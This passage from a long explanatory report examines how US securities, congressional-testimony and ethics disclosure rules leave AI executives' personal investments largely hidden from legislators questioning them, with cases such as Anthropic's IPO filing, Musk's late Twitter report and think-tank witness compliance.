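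Only Item 404 among these requirements deals with counterparty holdings. It requires a company to describe any transaction of more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, a 5% shareholder or a close relative of any of them has a material interest, and to give the approximate dollar value of that interest. The instructions to Item 404 exempt an interest that comes only from owning less than 10% of the other company, being one of its directors, or both. They also exempt limited partners who have less than 10% of a partnership that deals with the company.

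If OpenAI were a public company, it would have to describe a large contract with Helion, because Altman owns a third of Helion, well above the 10% threshold. His large stake in Reddit would have been exempt because it was slightly less than 9% of the company.

### Why private companies escape

Schedules 13D and 13G and the insider reports apply only to companies that have registered a class of shares under Section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act. A company must register shares that it lists on a stock exchange. It must also register if it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or financial expertise.

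A holder of record is a person or entity on the company's list of shareholders. A venture fund with hundreds of partners normally counts as one holder, and employees who received their shares as pay don't count. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can therefore stay below the limit even if thousands of people will profit from its growth.

Items 403 and 404 don't apply either until a company files a registration statement to sell shares to the public or has to file annual reports with the SEC. A private company that raises money from investors usually files only Form D, a short notice that lists the company's directors and executive officers and the amount raised, but not anyone's stake.

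Investors in private companies can protect themselves by contract. A fund that invests $1 billion, for example, can insist on seeing the full list of shareholders first. Legislators have no such contract, so they lose more information than investors do when a company is private, although Congress wrote the disclosure rules to benefit investors.

### What a senator could have looked up on 8 May 2025

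The four executives who testified to the Senate Commerce Committee that day came from companies at different stages. Lisa Su was chief executive of AMD and Brad Smith was vice chair and president of Microsoft, both of which had been public for decades. In a few minutes, an aide could have taken Su's and Smith's shareholdings from the latest proxy statements, updated them from Form 4 reports and multiplied them by that morning's share prices.

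Michael Intrator's company, CoreWeave, went public in late March, about six weeks before the hearing. Its prospectus listed Intrator's stake in the Item 403 table. Anyone who had owned more than 5% since before the listing had until 15 May, a week after the hearing, to file a Schedule 13G. If the committee had met in February, neither document would have been public.

The prospectus also reported that Microsoft had supplied 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. OpenAI had just signed a contract with CoreWeave worth up to $11.9 billion and was to receive $350 million of its shares. A senator could have learned from this that three of the four witnesses represented companies with large financial ties to each other. Those ties were relevant because all four witnesses gave similar advice.

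OpenAI had filed nothing, so the aide would have had to look for Altman's name in other companies' documents. Reddit's 2024 prospectus listed him among the company's largest shareholders. Until April 2025 he had also chaired Oklo, a public company that designs small nuclear fission reactors, and he appeared in its ownership table because he was chairman. A well-prepared senator could therefore have known about this connection when Altman spoke hopefully about fission at the hearing. His larger interest, in the fusion company Helion, appeared in no such table because Helion was private. The press had reported that investment, and Marcus's blog post mentioned his interest in Y Combinator.

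The aide would have found less about Su, Smith and Intrator than a first look suggests, because their filings covered shares in their own companies. If any of them had money in a venture fund or owned part of a private supplier, the filings would normally have omitted it unless a transaction came under Item 404. Securities law organizes disclosure by company because an investor wants to know about one company at a time, and nobody has to publish a full list of an executive's holdings. Su's record was much more informative than Altman's about her stake in her employer, but not necessarily about her other holdings.

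### Elon Musk's late report on Twitter

Even where the rules apply, people sometimes miss the deadline. According to the SEC, Musk passed 5% of Twitter in mid-March 2022 and had to report it by 24 March. He filed on 4 April, 11 days late, and by then he owned more than 9%. Twitter's share price rose by over a quarter that day.

Between the deadline and the filing, Musk bought more than $500 million of shares from people who did not know he was building a stake. The SEC calculated that he paid these sellers at least $150 million less than he would have if he had reported on time.

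The SEC sued Musk in January 2025. The case ended with a payment of $1.5 million (Bramwell, 2026, *U.S. Judge Allows SEC-Musk Deal Despite ‘Significant Misgivings’*). *Wary judge greenlights dubious Musk-SEC deal despite 'significant misgivings'* (Raw Story, 2026) reported that the deal spared Musk a judgment against him personally, and that the judge thought it raised red flags but that the law gave her little room to reject it. In her opinion of 8 July 2026, she wrote that whether the outcome was fair was "for our citizenry to decide at the ballot box" (quoted in Washenko, 2026, *Judge approves $1.5 million SEC-Musk settlement over Twitter investment*).

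The jump in Twitter's price is good evidence that the information mattered to investors, and the rule did eventually lead to its disclosure. But the $1.5 million penalty was small. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge approves Musk’s $1.5m SEC Twitter settlement despite ‘red flags’*, compares it with the $150 million of alleged harm, of which it is 1%. If the SEC's figure is right, a buyer in Musk's position gains far more by filing late than he loses by paying the penalty. The settlement also came more than four years after the missed deadline. A legislature can't rely on penalties of this size to make a billionaire report on time, and members can't use a report that arrives 11 days after a hearing to question the witness.

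### What Anthropic's filing revealed

Three companies that build AI began going public in 2026. AP (2026) described OpenAI as the last of the three to file, after SpaceX and Anthropic. To go public, a company files a registration statement on Form S-1. It can first submit a confidential draft for SEC staff to review, but it must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

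Anthropic submitted its draft registration statement to the SEC on 1 June and released the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. For almost five months, SEC staff could read a document about the company's finances and ownership that members of Congress could not. Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share on 18 November.

Anthropic's filing publicly detailed its founders' shares. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that each of the seven owned about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. At the offering price, chief executive Dario Amodei's 240.6 million shares were worth almost $20 billion before any sales. Senators had no comparable account of his holdings when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023.

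A 1.4% stake would not by itself require a Schedule 13D or 13G. These stakes are public because Anthropic had to publish an ownership table and list the shareholders selling in the offering, who included all seven founders. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began, and according to the filing, people often call him a co-founder, but he does not appear in the table. His stake may be worth billions of dollars, but it remains undisclosed, so a senator questioning him at a hearing could not learn its size from the prospectus.

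Rule 13d-3 determines what counts toward each founder's total. The total includes about 2.2 million options and 640,000 stock units (promises of shares) that fall within the 60-day limit, and excludes any that vest later. For Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, it includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her spouse.

Dario Amodei's entry also includes shares that he controls but does not profit from. The table lists him with about 245 million shares, but 4.6 million of them are in donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants to charities after giving the money away. He no longer owns these shares, but he still votes them under proxy agreements, which makes him their beneficial owner. At $83 each, they are worth about $380 million. Lichtenberg subtracted them when estimating Amodei's fortune, and a senator making the same estimate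 would need to subtract them too.

Anthropic has separated control from profit on a much larger scale with a single share, called Class F, which has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no economic rights. A company that the seven founders set up and control holds the share. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through the Class F share, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. The founders own about 10% of the company between them, far less than their share of the votes, so a legislator would need to know both figures to judge their wealth and their power over the company.

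The founders have also promised to give most of their money away, so the number in the table is a less certain guide to their motives. A founder who keeps a fifth of $20 billion still has $4 billion at stake, and may also want the shares to rise for the sake of the charities. The table doesn't show how much this matters, but a senator can use its figures to ask about it.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 20 May, about three weeks before its shares were expected to start trading (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). Form S-1 requires the Item 403 table and the Item 404 descriptions, so anyone can now look up how much of SpaceX is held by Musk, its chief executive. The company must also describe its larger transactions with his other businesses if he has a material interest in the transactions.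 If Musk advised a committee on AI, its members could learn more about his business conflicts than when SpaceX was private, though still only those involving SpaceX and any other public company he helps to run.

OpenAI's IPO paperwork remains confidential. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported the submission on 8 June. Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman told a conference in November that the company expected to be ready to go public the following year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the likely date in the first half of 2027. Until OpenAI publishes its registration statement, the best public evidence about its leaders' holdings is what Musk's lawyers elicited in Oakland.

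When OpenAI publishes its ownership table, the table should include Brockman's shares. The section on related-party transactions should cover Helion if it has a contract with OpenAI large enough to require disclosure. Altman's interest through Y Combinator will probably be missing from both, because as a limited partner he cannot vote or sell the fund's shares. If the board has given him no equity by then, the table could correctly list him as owning no shares.

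## What Congress asks its witnesses to disclose

Securities filings do not show everything a witness owns, but a committee can ask the witness. The House of Representatives' Truth in Testimony rule, clause 2(g)(5) of House Rule XI, requires witnesses from outside government to disclose certain payments and positions. The rule does not cover investments, and it does not apply in the Senate, where Altman testified in 2023 and 2025.

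### Federal grants first, then foreign governments

The House introduced the disclosures in January 1997, when it rewrote an older clause on witness statements. *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, the House's official manual of procedure, records the amendment. Committees were to collect a curriculum vitae and some information about federal money from each outside witness. Members have reason to want to know whether a witness who urges Congress to expand a programme works for an organisation that the programme pays.

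The House Committee on Armed Services' *Disclosure Form for Witnesses Concerning Federal Contract and Grant Information* (2013) required witnesses to give the amount and source of any federal grant or contract that they, or an organisation they represented, had received in the current fiscal year or the previous two. They had to disclose this money even if it was unrelated to the hearing.

In 2015, the House added foreign money to what it asks witnesses to disclose. The *New York Times* had reported the year before that foreign governments were giving millions of dollars to think tanks in Washington, whose scholars often testify. Representative Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, proposed that witnesses disclose such funding. She acknowledged that the money "may not distort the testimony" but wanted members to be able to judge for themselves. This account comes from *Foreign Influence at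 the Witness Table?*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

The same amendment also narrowed the rule by requiring witnesses, from 2015, to disclose federal or foreign government money only if it was related to the subject of the hearing. In practice, witnesses decided for themselves what was related. POGO found that none of the forms it examined from experts at the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, listed any related foreign funding. The council's own annual report listed more than a dozen foreign governments or government-owned companies as major donors, including the United Arab Emirates, which gave at least $1 million in 2017. One hearing was about defeating terrorism in Syria. A witness could reasonably have considered Emirati money unrelated to that subject, though a member could reasonably have disagreed because the Emirates had been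 involved in Syria's civil war.

### Witnesses who represent only themselves

The rule applies to money received by the witness or by "an entity represented by the witness". An expert who works for a think tank but testifies in a personal capacity represents nobody else, so the expert need not disclose the think tank's funding. POGO reported that the House Rules Committee had given some think tanks this guidance. A committee spokesman said it depends on whether the invitation asks the expert to appear as an individual. A committee can therefore remove most of the disclosure duty by how it words the invitation.

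A decent argument for the exception is that these witnesses don't speak for their employers. The Brookings Institution, a large think tank, takes no institutional positions, and its scholars disagree with one another in public. A professor who testifies doesn't speak for the university either, and may not know who its donors are. But committees invite these people largely because of where they work. POGO noted that members almost always introduced Brookings scholars by their Brookings titles, and that several cited Brookings research in their testimony.

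Brookings scholars testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee seven times between 2016 and 2018, each time stating that the views were their own. Six of those times, they still answered yes to the question about foreign money and attached links to the institution's donor lists. The lists gave donations in broad ranges, so they would not have met the rule's requirement for exact amounts if the rule had applied.

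Naz Durakoglu of the Atlantic Council testified in 2017 on democracy in Turkey. A Turkish government agency was one of the council's donors, but the council said she had not known about the money when she filled in her disclosure form. She told POGO that she had no personal link to the money. When she tried to amend the form, the subcommittee's staff told her that this was unnecessary, and also impossible because the original was already in the record.

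The exception is more useful to people with several roles, such as former officials who sit on corporate boards, than to a serving chief executive, whom a committee normally invites to speak for the company. In March 2019 Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that this was a time to "double down" on NATO. She identified herself by her former post and her position at WestExec, a consulting firm she had co-founded. She was also a director of Booz Allen Hamilton, a technology company with a contract from NATO's communications agency. Shaw (2021) reported in *Rules Package Closes Witness Conflicts Loophole* that her disclosure form did not mention that seat. She was not representing Booz Allen, so the rule at the time did not clearly require her to disclose it.

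In the second case in Shaw's article, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, testified in September 2020 to a House Armed Services subcommittee about the use of AI in national security. He was a director of Raytheon, which had AI-related contracts with the Defense Department. The committee did not post his form, so the public could not tell whether he had disclosed the directorship to its members. Shaw's article includes no reply from Flournoy or Work and does not accuse either of breaking the law. Both had long experience that would by itself explain their opinions, but the members hearing them had no reliable way to weigh that experience against the influence of a board seat.

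### The fiduciary question and the current rule

The House responded to cases like these in January 2021, when Katie Porter, a California Democrat, proposed that witnesses disclose whether they hold a fiduciary position, such as director, officer or adviser, in any organization with an interest in the hearing. The question is about the witness's own positions, so it applies even to those who testify in a personal capacity. Flournoy and Work would both have had to answer yes if Booz Allen and Raytheon counted as having an interest in their hearings.

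The Congressional Research Service set out the full rule in July 2025. With the written statement, a witness from outside government must submit:

- a curriculum vitae;
- any federal grants or contracts, and any contracts, grants or payments from foreign governments, that the witness or an organisation the witness represents received in the past 36 months, if they relate to the subject of the hearing;
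- whether the witness is a fiduciary of "any organization or entity that has an interest in the subject matter".

The witness must disclose the amount and source of the federal money and the amount and country of origin of the foreign money. The committee must publish the disclosures 24 hours before the witness appears if practicable, and no later than one day after.

The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, which is investigating Altman's outside investments, has printed an out-of-date version of the House's witness disclosure rule. Its *Rules of the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2025) reproduces wording from before 2021, which has no fiduciary question and a look-back period of the current calendar year and the previous two. The current text appears in the House Committee on Rules' *Rules Adopted by the Committees of the House of Representatives* (2025) and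 agrees with the Congressional Research Service's account. House rules bind every committee regardless of what its booklet contains, so the error changes nobody's obligations, but a witness's lawyer who relied on the booklet could fill in the form wrongly.

Committees may ask witnesses for more than the House requires, and some do. The Natural Resources Committee asks about litigation involving the federal government. The Foreign Affairs Committee asks about foreign contracts that a witness is still negotiating, and has asked on its form whether the witness is registered as a foreign agent. The Armed Services Committee asks about funding from defence contractors. None of these questions deals with shares, but they show that a committee could add one that does by changing its own rules, without waiting for the whole House.

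Some committee chairs have instead narrowed what witnesses must disclose. According to Co-Equal's *Guide to Oversight Procedural Rules in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2023), they read the rule's phrase "to the greatest extent practicable" as letting a witness from an organisation with a great many government contracts list only those that the witness worked on or that concern the hearing. This is a sensible way to keep the form readable, since a large technology company could have thousands of contracts, but it gives the biggest contractors the most discretion over what to disclose.

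### What the form leaves out

*Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Ramzanali, 2025) is a form that Asad Ramzanali, a technology-policy expert, completed for an AI hearing before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its seven items cover the witness's name and title, whom the witness represents, whether that is a government body, grants and contracts, fiduciary positions and a curriculum vitae. Ramzanali wrote that he represented "self" and entered "N/A" for government money. No item covers shares, options, funds, trusts or payments from private companies.

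The committee's form went beyond the House rule in one respect, reaching back to January 2020, well over the required 36 months. On fiduciary positions it kept to the minimum, a yes-or-no question, and a witness who ticks yes does not have to name the organisation. Other committees have designed this item differently. For example, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's 2021 *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* requires witnesses to name the organisations.

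If Altman had given his May 2025 testimony to the Energy and Commerce Committee instead of the Senate, he would have ticked yes because he was chief executive of OpenAI. That answer would have been complete without mentioning Helion, which he also chaired. His curriculum vitae might have named Helion, but witnesses choose what to put in one.

| Fact about Altman in May 2025 | Would the House form have revealed it? |
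|---|---|
| OpenAI's federal contracts related to the hearing | Yes, with amounts and sources |
| His position at OpenAI | Yes |
| His chairmanship of Helion | Not by name, unless he listed it in his curriculum vitae |
| His shares in Helion | No |
| His interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator | No |

The fiduciary question does not cover limited partners in venture funds. They owe the fund no duty, so they can truthfully answer no, however much their investment is worth. But an unpaid advisory board member at a small charity with an interest in AI has to answer yes.

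If a fund owned by a foreign state buys shares in an AI company, the purchase is arguably a payment "originating with a foreign government", and the company's chief executive would have to report the amount when testifying at a relevant hearing. The committee could then learn the size of the foreign state's investment in the company but not the size of the chief executive's own.

The House rule does not cover private money, even when it comes from abroad. Responsible Statecraft's *Dark-money think tanks dominate House Foreign Affairs witness list* reported that the South Korean conglomerate Hanwha paid the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, at least $5.8 million between 2007 and 2015. Hanwha made land mines and an autonomous weapon, and Heritage opposed international bans on such weapons without disclosing the funding. Because Hanwha is a company and not a government, a Heritage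 scholar testifying on those weapons today could comply with the House rule without disclosing the payments.

Sam Bankman-Fried's testimony on cryptocurrency is the closest precedent for an AI executive advising Congress on how to regulate the executive's own business. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and testified before the House Financial Services Committee in December 2021, the Senate Agriculture Committee in February 2022 and the House Agriculture Committee that May. The committees knew that he spoke for FTX and would profit from rules that suited it. He also owned about 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that used the exchange. The House rule did not require him to report that stake, and the Senate required no disclosure form.

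FTX collapsed in November 2022 after it emerged that Alameda had been using FTX customers' money. A year later, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and he was sentenced to 25 years. A form listing "Alameda Research, 90%" would have shown every member before the questioning began that the owner of the exchange also owned one of its customers. Members might then have asked how FTX treated Alameda. The form would not have exposed the fraud, and the press had already written about the connection between the firms.

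### How well witnesses comply

POGO made the most systematic check of the rule. It looked at the publicly available forms of outside witnesses who appeared before three House committees between 2016 and 2018, after the House had added foreign money to the required disclosures but before it added fiduciary positions.

| House committee | What POGO found |
|---|---|
| Foreign Affairs | About 10% of witnesses filed no form; 77% filed one and reported no related foreign funding |
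| Armed Services | No form was publicly available for about 77% of witnesses |
| Appropriations | About 26% filed no form; 4% (seven witnesses) reported foreign funding, and three of the seven gave the required details |

These numbers combine different failures. The Armed Services Committee told POGO that it had received forms it had not posted, and that a staff change had made the missing ones hard to find. It put at least three online after POGO asked. The 77% is therefore mainly evidence about the committee's record-keeping, and some of those witnesses may have complied fully. In the Foreign Affairs Committee, a witness who reported no related funding may have been telling the truth. Subtracting both groups leaves roughly one witness in eight who reported any related funding.

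Even careful filers fell short of the rule. Experts from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, appeared before the Foreign Affairs Committee 21 times in the period. They reported related foreign funding six times and none 14 times, and one form was missing. POGO credited the centre with giving a usable picture of its foreign funding, but the centre had combined the contributions of several countries, when the rule requires the amount from each.

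Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, has studied the same committee twice. The institute is a think tank that argues for a less military foreign policy, so it has a stake in discrediting some of the organisations it writes about. The magazine's 2021 study covered 622 outside witnesses over the previous two Congresses. Of the 237 who came from think tanks, fewer than 30% were from institutions that fully disclosed their donors. If an institution keeps its donors secret, outsiders can't check what its scholars put on the form.

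The later study, in Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress*, found that 90 of 137 think-tank witnesses since 2021, nearly two thirds, had testified in a personal capacity. The practice remained common after the reform, whose supporters had hoped to end it. Porter's question had exposed board seats but left the exception for employers' funding in place. One witness, Elisabeth Braw of the American Enterprise Institute, first wrote on her form that she represented her employer, then crossed this out and wrote that she represented herself.

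The magazine also reported that 89% of think-tank witnesses worked for organisations that took money from foreign governments, that over half of these witnesses disclosed none of it, and that a third of all think-tank witnesses came from organisations that publish no donors. The 89% and the third can both be correct only if the 89% excludes witnesses from organisations that publish no donors. Many of the witnesses who disclosed nothing complied with the rule, because the money was unrelated to their hearing or because they testified on their own behalf. The study is therefore better evidence of how much the rule permits than of how often witnesses break it.

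Witnesses sometimes disclose private funding when asked directly. At an Armed Services hearing on the Pentagon's plan to build swarms of autonomous drones, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute disclosed that the institute received funding from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics. The Foreign Affairs Committee did not ask its witnesses about private funding. Think tanks whose witnesses testified there between 2021 and 2024 had received at least $20 million from the hundred largest Pentagon contractors, but the witnesses reported none of it.

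All of these studies count organisations' income, mostly from governments. Nobody has counted how many witnesses owned shares in the companies they discussed, and the forms do not contain the data needed to do so. The compliance record is relevant to AI executives because it shows how people behave when they are required to judge their own conflicts of interest and nobody checks the result.

### Leaving something out

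The House has no specific penalty for a witness who files a false or incomplete form. POGO concluded that the only consequence is the threat of a critical statement by a member on the House floor. Some committees' rules allow them to exclude a witness who fails to submit a written statement, and those rules could in principle apply to a witness who omits the required disclosures from the statement. However, a committee that has announced a hearing with a famous executive is unlikely to exclude the executive over an incomplete form.

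A breach of the rule is unlikely to stop a bill either. A member of the House can raise a point of order, a formal objection that the House has broken its own rules. Under the clause, an objection to how a committee held its hearings counts against a bill only if a member of that committee raised it there in good time and the committee dealt with it improperly. A member who learns of a witness's interest a month after the hearing is too late to object.

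Witnesses can still face criminal prosecution, and the Oversight Committee's form warns them that knowingly falsifying or concealing material information is a crime under section 1001, which covers documents that a House rule requires. But omitting a fact can be a crime only if a question on the form required the witness to disclose it, and people disagree about what the questions mean. When Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former personal lawyer, testified in February 2019, Representative Mark Meadows accused him of lying on his form. The Investigative Reporting Workshop reported that Cohen and several legislators then argued about what he had been required to disclose.

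The case of Sue Mi Terry shows how a witness can satisfy a disclosure form with a literally correct answer. Terry, a former CIA analyst and Korea expert, testified to the House three times between 2016 and 2022 and stated each time that she was not a registered foreign agent. Federal prosecutors indicted her in July 2024, accusing her of secretly working for South Korea in return for luxury goods, expensive dinners and funding for a policy programme. They alleged that she had prevented Congress from "fairly evaluating" her testimony. Her lawyer called the allegations unfounded and said she had often criticised the South Korean government.

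If the prosecutors were right, Terry's offence was that she had not registered, so "no" was an accurate answer to the question on the form. It would have been harder to answer "no" if the form had asked whether she had received anything of value from a foreign government. In other respects she disclosed more than most. Her 2022 form listed dozens of foreign-government gifts to the Wilson Center, the think tank where she worked, including amounts the centre had not published on its website. An indictment does not establish that its allegations are true.

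### No form in the Senate

The Senate has no counterpart to the House rule, though POGO urged it to adopt one. Responsible Statecraft reported in 2024 that the Senate did not require any witnesses to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Senate committees write their own rules and could add a requirement, but they normally ask only for a written statement.

Senators depend on what witnesses volunteer and on their own questions. A written question was decisive in the case of Robert Litan, an economist associated with Brookings. In July 2015 Litan told a Senate subcommittee that a proposed rule on conflicts of interest among financial advisers could cost small savers dearly. He cited a study he had written with another economist, and disclosed that it was funded by Capital Group, a large investment manager with an obvious interest in the outcome.

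Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supported the proposed rule, followed up in writing. Litan replied that the company had paid $85,000 for the study and commented on drafts, and that he had received $38,800 of the money. Warren sent the details to the president of Brookings in September and described the work as editorially compromised. Litan had maintained that the conclusions were his own. He resigned at once, formally for breaking a recent Brookings rule that barred its unpaid outside fellows from using its name when they testified.

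Litan had disclosed more than any rule required, but this did not protect him. Members knew the funder's name from the start, but Warren found the amount and the company's part in the drafting damaging. His defenders thought Brookings had punished an honest scholar because a powerful senator disliked his findings. Some witnesses will have concluded that it is safer to disclose less. The case also shows that a well-prepared senator can obtain such details without a disclosure rule, provided the witness has first given a clue about where to look.

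In 2010 Reuters examined 96 statements by 82 academics who had testified to the House and Senate committees that oversee banking. The statements dated from late 2008 to early 2010, when Congress was rewriting the rules for banks in response to the financial crisis. Reuters compared the statements with the academics' online résumés and found that about a third of the statements did not mention the author's financial affiliations. These academics had not disclosed the affiliations to the legislators they were advising, although the information was publicly available online.

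The Reuters review is the closest thing to a study of AI executives' financial interests, because it looked at private interests in an industry that Congress was about to regulate. It probably understates how common such interests were, because résumés list directorships and consulting work but not shares. The review would have missed an economist whose only interest was a large holding of bank stock.

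### The gap in lobbying law

Companies that lobby Congress must report it under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, but the act excludes testimony. Its definition of a lobbying contact leaves out anything a person says to a congressional committee as a witness or submits for the public record of a hearing. It also leaves out written replies to an official's request for specific information, which would cover most answers to senators' follow-up questions. The exclusion is sensible because the act is meant to reveal private approaches to officials, and hearings are usually public already.

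The exclusion has a limited effect on disclosure of financial interests, because lobbyists do not have to list their personal investments in lobbying reports. The reports cover the client, the issues, the people who lobbied and the amount the client spent.

The act also does not necessarily cover a chief executive who meets legislators in private. Those conversations can be lobbying contacts, but a person counts as a lobbyist for an employer only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time they work for that employer over three months. Altman could meet party leaders for several days in June 2026 and stay far below that threshold. OpenAI would have to include the cost of the trip in its own reports, which would show that the company had lobbied on AI but not that Altman also had money in power companies and drug developers.

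### Other legislatures

American states mostly ask witnesses whom they represent. In Illinois, for example, a person who wants to testify on a bill fills in an online witness slip with their name, any organisation they represent, and whether they support or oppose the bill. The slip is quick enough for thousands of citizens to complete, and legislators can quickly see which interested groups support or oppose the bill. A founder who owns a tenth of an affected company can fill in the slip as its representative without stating the size of the stake.

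Organisations that seek to influence EU law normally have to join the EU's lobbying register, the Transparency Register, before their representatives can speak at a European Parliament committee's public hearing. Each entry lists the organisation's aims, the laws it tracks, its EU grants and its estimated spending on lobbying. The same registration applies to lobbying and testimony, which closes the gap that American law leaves between them. But the register covers organisations, so an AI company's entry does not have to include what its chief executive owns.

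## What officials and members of Congress must disclose about themselves

The senators who questioned Altman in 2023 and 2025 had all filed public lists of their own investments. The Ethics in Government Act of 1978, which Congress passed after the Watergate scandal, requires senior people in all three branches of government to file these lists. *Report to Congress* (2005), by the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules in the executive branch, describes the act as part of an effort to improve public confidence in government.

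The president, the vice president, members of Congress, candidates for those offices and federal judges must file financial disclosure reports. So must federal employees who work for more than 60 days in the year and are paid above a set level, generally 120% of the base salary for the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale. According to the Congressional Research Service (2013), reports are due by 15 May and cover the previous calendar year.

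### What goes into the report

The U.S. Code requires "a full and complete statement" of the filer's finances. Filers list investments worth more than $1,000, investment income above $200, and most debts above $10,000. They also list outside positions, such as directorships and partnerships, even unpaid ones. Most of the financial categories also cover a spouse and dependent children. A filer can usually leave out the family home.

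Filers report most values in ranges. The lowest range for an asset is $1,001 to $15,000, and the highest is "over $50 million". For assets that belong only to a spouse or dependent child, the highest range is "over $1 million".

The bands work well for people of ordinary wealth but badly for billionaires. If Altman had filed a report for 2025, his $3.2 million stake in Cerebras would have been listed as between $1 million and $5 million. His stakes in Retro Biosciences ($258 million), Stripe ($633 million) and Helion ($1.65 billion) would all have fallen in the top band. A reader could have seen that his Helion stake was worth more than his Cerebras stake, but not that it was worth more than six times his Retro stake. Such reports also don't show which of a person's companies do business with one another, so a reader would have needed another source to learn of Helion's dealings with OpenAI.

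A presidential nominee for a Senate-confirmed post must file a financial disclosure report within five days of the nomination reaching the Senate, and must update the earned income figures by the first hearing. The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology holds such a post. If the president had nominated Altman to run the institute, senators would have had a list of his investments before they questioned him. No rule required him to provide such a list when he told senators in 2025 that he doubted the institute needed to write AI standards.

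### Looking inside funds and trusts

The ethics rules generally require filers to report the assets held inside trusts and funds. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Trusts, estates, and investment funds*, this requirement covers any trust, estate, fund or "other financial arrangement" that pays income to the filer, spouse or dependent child, or in which one of them has a beneficial interest. "Beneficial interest" here means a right to the money. The SEC's test for a beneficial owner is narrower and is based on the power to vote or sell.

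The main exception is for an excepted investment fund, for which the filer names the fund and not its contents. A fund has to pass three tests, which the Office of Government Ethics sets out in its guide for filers:

1. It is widely held, which ethics officials take to mean more than 100 participants.
2. It is either open to the public or widely diversified.
3. The filer neither controls its investments nor has the ability to.

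The Code of Federal Regulations defines a fund as "widely diversified" if it holds no more than 5% of its portfolio in any one issuer other than the US government, and no more than 20% in any one economic or geographic sector.

A limited partner in a typical venture fund passes the third test, because the general partner chooses the investments. Many venture funds fail the first test because they have fewer than 100 investors. The second test is the hardest to pass. Because venture funds are private, they would have to be widely diversified to pass it, and a fund that invests mostly in technology companies has far more than 20% in one sector. One successful investment can also grow past the 5% limit. The filer would therefore normally have to list the fund's portfolio, or at least each company in which the filer's own share is worth more than $1,000.

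The limited partner in the earlier example would have to list the $80 million interest on the ethics report, under the AI company's name and in the top band, even though securities law did not require its disclosure. Altman would probably also have had to report his interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, because nearly all of the many companies Y Combinator backs are in technology.

The same tests give different results for other arrangements:

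| Arrangement | Must the filer list what it holds? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Large mutual fund | No | It is open to the public, has many investors and is outside the filer's control |
| Brockman's percentage of Altman's family fund | Almost certainly | A family's private fund is unlikely to have more than 100 participants |
| Trust that a grandparent set up | No, if the filer, spouse and children don't know what it holds | The filer did not create it and cannot favour holdings they don't know about |
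| Qualified blind trust | No | An independent trustee keeps the holdings secret from the filer |

An official sets up a qualified blind trust by handing assets to an independent trustee, who can sell them and buy others without telling the official. The relevant ethics office must approve the trust. PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §13104*, a summary of the statute, explains that the official must give that office the trust documents and a list of assets within 30 days of approval. If the trustee or the official passes on forbidden information, the Justice Department can sue for up to $10,000 if the breach is wilful and $5,000 if it is negligent.

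An official who puts assets in a blind trust knows what they are, and continues to have a conflict of interest over each one until the trustee sells it. A trustee can sell Microsoft shares in a morning, but may need months to find a buyer for a third of a private fusion company. A founder could therefore put such a stake in a blind trust and still know for years that the trust owned it.

The law does not require anyone to use a blind trust. President Trump has not put his assets in one and has continued to trade stocks in office, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in *Trump’s AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026). The *Post* found that his family's businesses had become increasingly tied to the AI boom while he resisted calls to slow the technology down.

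### Six weeks to report a trade

Annual reports can disclose a trade more than a year after it happens. If a senator bought shares in January 2025, the annual report showing them would not be due until May 2026. The STOCK Act of 2012 shortened the wait for trades in individual stocks and similar securities. Members of Congress must report a trade above $1,000 within 30 days of learning of it, and no later than 45 days after the trade. The act also confirmed that they are not exempt from the ban on insider trading, or trading on important information that the public doesn't have.

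The standard penalty for a late report is $200, which is 0.04% of a $500,000 trade. The Attorney General can sue a filer who "knowingly and willfully" falsifies or omits required information, but willfulness is much harder to prove than lateness. Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026) describes the STOCK Act as "rarely enforced".

Late reports are common. Business Insider counted 78 members, roughly one in seven, who failed to report trades properly during the Congress that sat from 2021 to 2023. Many blamed clerical mistakes or said they had not known about a trade by a spouse or broker. Outsiders usually learn that a report is late when the member files it, so the count would miss most trades that nobody reported.

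The best-known test of the act came at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 13 February 2020, about a week before the stock market began to fall, Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, sold shares in 33 transactions. He had access to government briefings on threats to the country. His report gave the values in ranges, which added up to between $628,000 and $1.72 million. The SEC later put the total above $1.6 million.

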